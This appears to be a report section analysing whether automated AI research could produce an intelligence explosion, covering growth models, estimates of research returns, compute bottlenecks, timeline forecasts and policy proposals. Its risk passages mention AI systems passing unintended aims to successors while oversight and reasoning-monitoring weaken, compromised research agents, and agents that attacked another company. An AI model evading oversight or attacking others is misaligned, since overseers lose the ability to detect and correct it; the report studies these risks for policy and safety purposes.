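Here A is the level of AI software, measured by how much a fixed set of chips can do with it, and R is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by only 52%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. With β at 0.4, each doubling of A lowers the pace by 24% unless research effort grows.

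While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. With full automation, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles whenever A does. The pace is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this as the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The table shows three invented cases with λ at 0.6 and a first doubling that takes six months.

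| | β = 0.4, r = 1.5 | β = 0.6, r = 1 | β = 0.8, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace after ten doublings | 4 times as fast | unchanged | a quarter as fast |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| Time for all ten doublings | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10 years |

AI does all the research in each case, but progress still slows down in the last one. Full automation is therefore not enough for a software intelligence explosion, meaning a self-sustaining acceleration through software alone.

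Automation could also bring a large jump at the start, before any feedback. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Hinton, Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates the size of the new workforce. OpenAI can generate roughly 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that all of OpenAI's inference capacity goes to research instead of customers, and that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than today's models.

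With λ at 0.6, a workforce a thousand times as large would raise the pace 63-fold. This estimate deserves little trust, because Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such models on growth rates of a few percent a year, and that even a very large workforce has to solve some problems one after another. The larger workforce would also speed up research only once, and whether the pace kept rising afterwards would depend on r.

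### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this in 2025 for three subfields of AI and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists two of these estimates, along with a second one for computer vision by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden and one for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

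| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below it.

Chan and colleagues turn these estimates into a timeline. Averaging over Ho and Whitfill's three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. Better software currently halves the compute needed to train a model to a given ability about every 4.5 months, and they take this as the length of the first doubling. If r stays the same and nothing else holds research back, the pace would be ten times today's after eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months.

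The 17-month estimate is more uncertain than the direction of the result. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, but λ is supposed to account for duplicated work, which would make the pace less than double. With r unchanged, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about three years if it is 0.6. The starting pace is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This corresponds to a doubling of efficiency about every nine months, which would turn the 17 months into 34. Their measure leaves out some kinds of progress, so it may understate the pace.

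A more basic weakness is that the estimates of r come from years when computing power grew very quickly, so some of the progress they credit to software may have needed the extra chips. The transformer, for example, brings large gains at high levels of compute but small ones at low levels. If progress did depend on the extra chips, r would be lower with a fixed stock of them. Other gaps suggest the estimates are too low. Most leave out post-training and better tools for agents, and counting researchers misses the possibility that one brilliant researcher achieves what any number of mediocre ones can't. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing in a field, which could push the result in either direction.

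### Better AI researchers and more of them

Tadepalli objects that the standard model treats research as a single quantity of labour, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, research instead requires combining a range of tasks. AI can improve by taking on more of these tasks (capability) or by doing more work with the same chips on the tasks it already performs (efficiency).

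An invented example with 100 equally important tasks and 100 people shows why one kind of improvement cannot replace the other. In the strictest version of the model, the task with the least labour limits overall output. The table gives AI labour as the number of people needed to do the same work.

| AI labour | Tasks AI can do | Labour on the scarcest task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 500 | 50 | 2 |
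| 5,000 | 50 | 2 |
| 500 | 99 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 99 | 51 |

In the second row, the 100 people work only on the 50 tasks that AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets two people. Ten times as much AI labour doesn't raise output, because those 50 tasks still limit it. If AI can instead do 49 more tasks, its 500 units of labour are spread over almost all the work, and with the people's help each task gets six units. A large gain requires both the extra AI labour and the ability to do the extra tasks.

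A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires returns above 1 for both kinds of progress. Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. The computing needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at the leading laboratories has been growing by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the logarithms of these factors is 1.07.

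Tadepalli estimates the capability returns from METR's time horizon. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth since 2023 to software and the rest to more computing power. The distribution of task lengths in METR's own collection implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Together, these figures give capability returns of 3.45.

On these figures both conditions hold, though one barely does. To account for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In 37% only capability improved fast enough, in 7% only efficiency did, and in 7% neither did. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

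Tadepalli's finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws. Research accelerated in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The estimate closest to the quantity the model uses is based on the prices of running openly available models. Used alone, it would give efficiency returns of 1.36 instead of 1.07. But it covers few models and less than two years, and Tadepalli averaged it with slower estimates based on training.

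The capability figure is less certain than its size suggests, because METR's tasks are better specified than most research and the agents that wrote whole papers in 2026 failed at judgement rather than engineering. If some research tasks do not get easier for AI as its time horizon grows, the human share will shrink more slowly than the model predicts.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues wanted a test for self-accelerating progress that applies before AI research is fully automated. They add up two effects of a 1% improvement in AI software on the rate of further improvement. The direct effect is how much earlier discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The indirect effect is the gain in AI's abilities multiplied by how much those abilities add to research. Progress accelerates by itself if the sum is above 1%.

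Suppose the direct effect of 1% better software is 0.4%. The same improvement also raises AI's abilities by 0.5%, and each 1% of ability adds 0.8% to the pace of research, so the indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4%. The sum is 0.8%, which is below 1%, so progress slows down without more staff or chips. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, the indirect effect would be 0.8% and the sum 1.2%, so progress would accelerate. With full automation, the two effects are 1 − β and λ, and the condition for acceleration becomes the familiar r > 1.

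To apply this test, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They roughly calculate that each one-point gain on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. Since coding agents appeared, each point has added about 9%. Epoch AI estimates that leading models gain 14 points a year, which at 9% a point would multiply research productivity by 3.3 a year, compared with the 7.1 required. The loop is therefore well short of this threshold, although the gain per point has been rising.

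The 9% is based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. METR's 2025 trial showed how unreliable such reports can be, so the true figure could be lower. Crossing 15% would not guarantee a lasting acceleration, because the strength of each effect can change. An acceleration may last for a while and then stop when an input runs short. But Whitfill and Cunningham write in their METR note that the evidence for such limits is not overwhelming and that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

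They also consider an acceleration confined to narrow abilities. AI might keep getting better at optimising software against a score while its other abilities improve slowly. Outsiders would then see dramatic gains on some benchmarks and much less change in the economy.

### Experiments, data and stubborn tasks

The most important omission from these models is probably computing power for experiments. AI researchers train models to test their ideas, and automating their work does not create more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can replace research computing. If labour replaces computing easily, millions of automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments, but otherwise most of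 them would be waiting for chips to run their experiments on.

Whether automated AI research would accelerate itself depends on how large useful experiments have to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. In that case, more efficient software does not allow more experiments. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments, each a hundredth of the size of its main training run. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company trains a better model with the same chips, and a test at a hundredth of that model's scale takes as much computing as before. The company can still run only 100 experiments, however many researchers propose them.

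But small experiments might be enough. Researchers already predict the loss of large models from much smaller ones, and better research could improve these predictions. In the search that found the optimiser Lion, gains on small tasks often did not carry over to larger ones, which is some reason for caution. The search still needed some large experiments, but it avoided most of them by retesting only the promising programs at larger scales. Whitfill and Wu could not settle the question, because they had data on four companies and their two methods of analysis disagreed.

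Data limits AI research less than it limits many other uses of AI. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, and people may be unable to write useful examples for systems that surpass them. But models have recently learned mathematics and programming by generating their own attempts and checking which succeed. Much of AI research suits this method because an agent can change a training program and measure the result, whereas an answer in biology may take months of laboratory work. An acceleration in software progress could therefore improve AI's skill at AI research long before it improved AI's knowledge of medicine.

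Some tasks may resist automation and, by Amdahl's law, limit the total speed-up. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column in World Commerce Review, describes a model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. In its basic version, growth becomes explosive once AI does only 13% of tasks. The threshold is this low because the model uses a formula in which extra output from one task can always make up for a shortage in another. If AI multiplies the output of 13% of the tasks by a thousand, total output rises 2.5-fold under this formula, and it keeps rising with more AI. Under Amdahl's law, the gain would never exceed 1.15-fold.

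Davidson and his co-authors regard bottlenecks as an important feature of AI's economics, so they do not rely on the 13%. They argue instead that the set of tasks left to humans can change. If AI takes over new tasks fast enough, the remaining ones lose importance before they can stop the acceleration. This is the same idea as Tadepalli's capability condition. The argument is mathematically sound, but Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

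### How long one round takes

The equations so far treat progress as continuous, as if each improvement took effect immediately. Real improvements come in rounds, since a model has to exist before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines how extreme an acceleration can become.

He illustrates this with a thought experiment that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI takes over the development of faster computers, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then runs on the faster machines and needs one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, so speed would double infinitely many times within that period. If no round can take less than three months, there would be only five doublings in those four years.

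| Years since the start | Doublings with no minimum | Doublings with a minimum of three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3.75 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | infinitely many | 5 |
| 5 | – | 9 |

The two columns match for almost four years. After that, growth with a minimum round length settles at four doublings a year. Ord proves that if rounds have a minimum length, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gain per round. In the standard continuous model, all growth faster than exponential does reach infinity in a finite time. He therefore expects an acceleration to pass through four phases: the human pace, a period of rising growth as AI shortens the rounds, steady growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau as improvements run out.

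Hardly anyone expects an actual infinity, so the proof mainly removes an artefact of the equations. But the length of a round also matters for more modest claims. Chan and colleagues calculate an acceleration that ends with software doubling every two weeks, while large training runs can take three months or more. If every gain had to wait for a new run, each run would have to deliver almost seven doublings, or about a hundredfold improvement over the previous model, which is hard to imagine.

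Some gains don't have to wait, though. Developers can improve the same model repeatedly through post-training, rewrite the software that runs it, or use more efficient training to reach a given ability sooner. Some of these rounds take days or less. Ord doubts that the fastest ones can achieve much alone, because an agent that keeps redesigning its own tools while its model stays the same soon runs out of improvements. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much these workarounds can help. A tenfold pace lasting for years therefore looks less plausible than their calculation implies, but a shorter burst or a two- or threefold increase doesn't face the same difficulty.

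Ord also warns that the shape of a curve depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic in the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Anyone who claims that AI progress is accelerating therefore needs a reason for choosing one scale over another. Even precise data about the past can't show that an acceleration will continue, because it may reach a limit soon after the data ends.

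### Lambert's losses in the loop

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI is improving itself but expects no runaway acceleration. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He thinks each round of self-improvement loses much of what it could have passed on to the next.

Automated research loses something when it aims at a single measure. An agent can lower a model's loss or raise one test score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the model elsewhere. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of good post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. People were excited about AutoML during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but he writes that AutoML never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did,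 but not to replace top researchers soon.

The gains also shrink as a researcher runs more agents at once. Three or four agents help a lot, and a few people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model tend to propose the same solutions. Finally, company leaders decide which experiments get billions of dollars' worth of chips, and he expects that to continue.

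The experiments with agents support parts of this. Anthropic's nine agents soon converged on a few approaches, and the agents in PostTrainBench raised models' scores on single tests without having to preserve the models' other abilities.

Losses alone do not rule out an acceleration. In the first invented case, doubling the researchers raised the pace by only 52%, yet the pace still quadrupled over ten doublings because the growing difficulty of finding ideas offset only part of each gain. Lambert's argument requires losses large enough to push r below 1, and he gives no estimate of their size. His point about 300 tasks a day also assumes that a person hands out the work. That assumption fits the laboratories of 2026, but the point would no longer apply if AI learned to plan research. His more durable objection is that narrow scores may be a poor substitute for judgement, which would leave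 AI research only partly automated.

### Feedback through chips

If better software alone were too weak to sustain the acceleration, AI could still help to make more and better chips. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology and chip production. AI is likely to automate the software loop first, and that loop has the shortest delays. Chip production comes last because it requires new factories.

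More chips change the growth model's outcome even before AI helps make them. In the third invented case, with r at 0.75, automated research slowed down because the number of chips was fixed. If computing capacity instead grows at a constant rate, research effort grows with it, and software eventually doubles three times for every doubling of capacity. Progress then continues at a steady rate. It accelerates if AI also makes capacity grow faster. Davidson and his co-authors find that feedback through software and hardware together can in principle produce an explosion even when some tasks are hard to automate, as long as AI takes over the work in both fields quickly enough.

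AI already helps with parts of chip design, including the layout of Google's TPUs. But shortages of memory and electricity were limiting new capacity in 2026, and a better layout relieves neither. Improving AI through better chips is also slow. Google needed 15 months for its first TPU, even though it was in a hurry and used existing factories. An acceleration that depended on chips would take years, unless AI also sped up manufacturing and construction.

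## Forecasts and policy proposals for automated AI research

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research, or all office work, range from 2027 to 2050. OpenAI's target is March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave his odds in May 2026, according to The Decoder. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast in April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). After METR's November report on Anthropic, the group moved its dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought it had moved them slightly too far. Chan and colleagues extended METR's time-horizon trend. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

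| Who | Date made | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (a target) |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
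| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | AI completes research projects that take people months | Mid-2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median, if it happens before 2100) |

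### Why the dates differ

Much of the spread in these forecasts arises because they predict different events. Kokotajlo's automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. His superhuman AI researcher exists roughly when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. People could still contribute at that point, so Clark's event, which excludes human involvement, may come later. The Forecasting Research Institute's event is the most demanding, because an AI could run a laboratory's experiments long before it could outdo most lawyers, accountants and teachers. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

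The choice of trend matters as much. Chan and colleagues assume that METR's time horizon, about 12 hours in early 2026, doubles every three months. At 160 working hours a month, the horizon would then reach about four years of work by mid-2028. It would reach almost ten months if it doubled every four months, in line with other recent estimates, and only a little over one month on the older seven-month trend.

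The 33-fold gap that Naam found between the benchmark trend and real work at OpenAI would delay these dates. If the gap stayed constant, making up for it would take five more doublings, or 20 months at four months each, which would move mid-2028 to early 2030. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would delay the date further.

The AI Futures Project relied most on METR's report on Anthropic, which implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given an acceleration that large less than a 4% chance by November. Lifland's own median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group now gets these dates from different methods:

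| What the method extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| The growing boost to research from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
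| Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but several rely on data from Anthropic, so an error in that data would affect all of those. The February date is the least robust, because the filter keeps the wrong runs if the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range. The date becomes later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May.

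The last method extends a quantity that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) introduced for programmers in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They subtract 1 from the speed-up and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate, so a speed-up of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5. They adopted this approach because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Self-reports also have problems, as METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed.

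The group has predicted faster progress than occurred before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. In November, however, the group judged AI's contribution to research to be five months ahead of the scenario. That estimate covers research at a single company, whereas the percentages cover many predictions about the industry.

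Forecasters also differ in whether they assume development will slow. The AI Futures Project's dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows it. OpenAI's target is conditional because the company says it will slow or stop development if it can't make its systems safe enough. Mowshowitz adds that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly shift a date. He therefore recommends plans that work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027.

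### What a rapid acceleration could do

In a 2025 survey, 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 called this a severe and urgent risk, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). The sample is small, and "could" does not specify how likely the experts thought an explosion was.

Chan and colleagues expect such an explosion to bring benefits forward by years or decades, including cures for diseases and factories that assemble products atom by atom. OpenAI hopes for cheaper advanced AI and better defences. But Chan and colleagues accept that even a superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because it would have to wait for laboratory experiments, supply chains for special materials, and regulators.

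Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a milder outcome, in which AI improves faster but stays the same kind of technology, and most people hardly notice. One reason is diminishing returns. By a common rule of thumb, cutting a model's errors from 10% to 1% takes ten times the resources, and cutting them to 0.1% takes another tenfold increase. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that better methods make computing about four times as effective each year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about 20 months, and at triple the pace it would take under seven. It is unclear whether users would notice fewer errors or entirely new abilities.

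If AI research were automated, society would have less time to adapt. In computer security, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI, so defences might keep up. Defence is harder in biology, because a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. An AI that can help design pathogens might also arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. But AI may surpass people in mathematics or programming long before it does so generally, which would leave time to respond.

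Automation itself endangers oversight because, as people do less of the research, they lose both the chance to find faults and the expertise to recognise them. A system with aims its developers did not intend could then pass those aims on to its successors. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that reading a model's written reasoning, one of the main ways to check its aims, is becoming less reliable (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

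In the RAND study *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also point to a threat from outside. Research agents have an insider's access to a company's code, data and models, so anyone who compromises one could subtly influence later systems. This risk exists at the present level of automation, whether or not progress accelerates.

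Automated research might also strengthen oversight, because an AI that can do research can work on safety. OpenAI reported in November that documented working time on safety and alignment at the company had risen by 77% between January and September. But it says it does not know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that it can't assume safety research will keep pace.

Finally, an acceleration could concentrate power. A country might turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. Within a country, leaders who can automate the work of officials and soldiers need fewer people to cooperate with them. The spread of technology counteracts this concentration. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. But if progress became ten times faster and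 the delay stayed the same, that gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's rate.

### Hinton's change of position

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He told the New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Comparing language models with brains had changed his mind. The models had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but contained far more knowledge than any one person, which suggested to him that backpropagation might be a better learning method than the brain's. Copies of a model can also combine what they learn by sharing weight changes, as chips do in every large training run, whereas people have to explain things to each other.

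In 2024 Hinton and Bengio co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with others, calling for safety research and proposing government oversight. By 2026 he had also signed a much more specific paper by Chan and colleagues, which argued that AI research itself might become automated and that governments should prepare now. Pachocki and Clark signed it too, so senior people at AI companies are now giving the warning that Hinton left Google to give. Signing a paper with 22 authors doesn't mean he holds every view in it. His expertise in neural networks also doesn't make his dates reliable, and he revised them himself in 2023. But it lends weight to his judgement that the learning method has no obvious ceiling at human ability.

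### Proposals to monitor, steer and adapt

Chan and colleagues want governments to know what happens inside AI companies. Developers would report how much research their AI systems do, how they supervise those systems, how fast their algorithms improve, and what goes wrong. They would also report how they divide spending among staff, experiments and running the AI systems that do research. Economists need these figures to better estimate r, the returns to research effort. Independent evaluators could test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as American inspectors do at nuclear plants. The strictest rules would apply only to the most advanced developers.

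RAND's findings support the case for reporting. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reports on the share of research that AI does, the computing power that AI-directed experiments use, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas. OpenAI's November survey provided some information on the last of these, but it relied on the company's own staff. Infobae reported that one employee had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

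Secrecy is the main obstacle, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report showed. Confidential reports to governments and auditors would keep sensitive details from competitors. OpenAI goes further and says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement.

Chan and colleagues suggest steering an acceleration by making further development conditional on safety measures, or by limiting how much AI abilities may increase in a given period. Inspectors would need ways to verify compliance, and data-centre operators would need procedures for pausing particular research programs. Some automated research might have to run on networks with no outside connection. They propose that countries share information about incidents, negotiate agreements and run war games. They also suggest offering prizes and computing time for research on safety and on treatments for neglected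 diseases.

Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use the same powers to slow down every company except one it favours, and that delay also postpones benefits. Some of their proposals for adaptation would therefore limit the state itself, by requiring government AI systems to follow the law and giving citizens access to AI that can help them expose abuses. Other proposals are for emergencies and include plans for responding to mass unemployment or loss of control, and medical defences against engineered diseases.

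### Calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The news agency ANI lists his three proposed steps as outside evaluators based inside companies, industry-wide coordination, and global cooperation. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. The Associated Press reported later that month that Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

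Pachocki also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, and he wants their current safety frameworks to become mandatory. But he thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences. Kahn calls this circular, because the proposed defence against powerful AI is more powerful AI. Pachocki's argument has some force against one company pausing alone, since its rivals would continue, but less against a general pause, which would also delay the systems that people need defending from. Lifland and colleagues favour a general pause, followed by an international agreement.

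Restricting only the most capable model may slow AI research less than it seems to, because it leaves most of the chips available for other research, although that research may be less dangerous. In August, OpenAI moved work on its unreleased Astra model to more secure systems. The computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in the following week, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, so the total hardly changed.

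Companies would also need a common measure of pace. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI published data in November on how its models' perplexity after pretraining had improved over time, and proposed using this measure for pacing. Perplexity is easy to compare if everyone uses the same text, but it doesn't capture improvements from post-training or better tools for agents, so a company could still advance in those areas.

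### Measures in force by November 2026

Most of the measures adopted so far are voluntary. Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. On 29 September six technology companies signed a legally unenforceable White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. This fits the Trump administration's general approach, which ETV Bharat describes as encouraging companies to police themselves.

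California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI, and the European Union has a code of practice. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Chan and colleagues find that the existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what developers must measure.

Companies' own safety thresholds are hard for outsiders to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in November, concluding that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own assessment. Meanwhile,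 Anthropic kept training new models and completed an internal one in September or October, around the time of Amodei's call to slow down.
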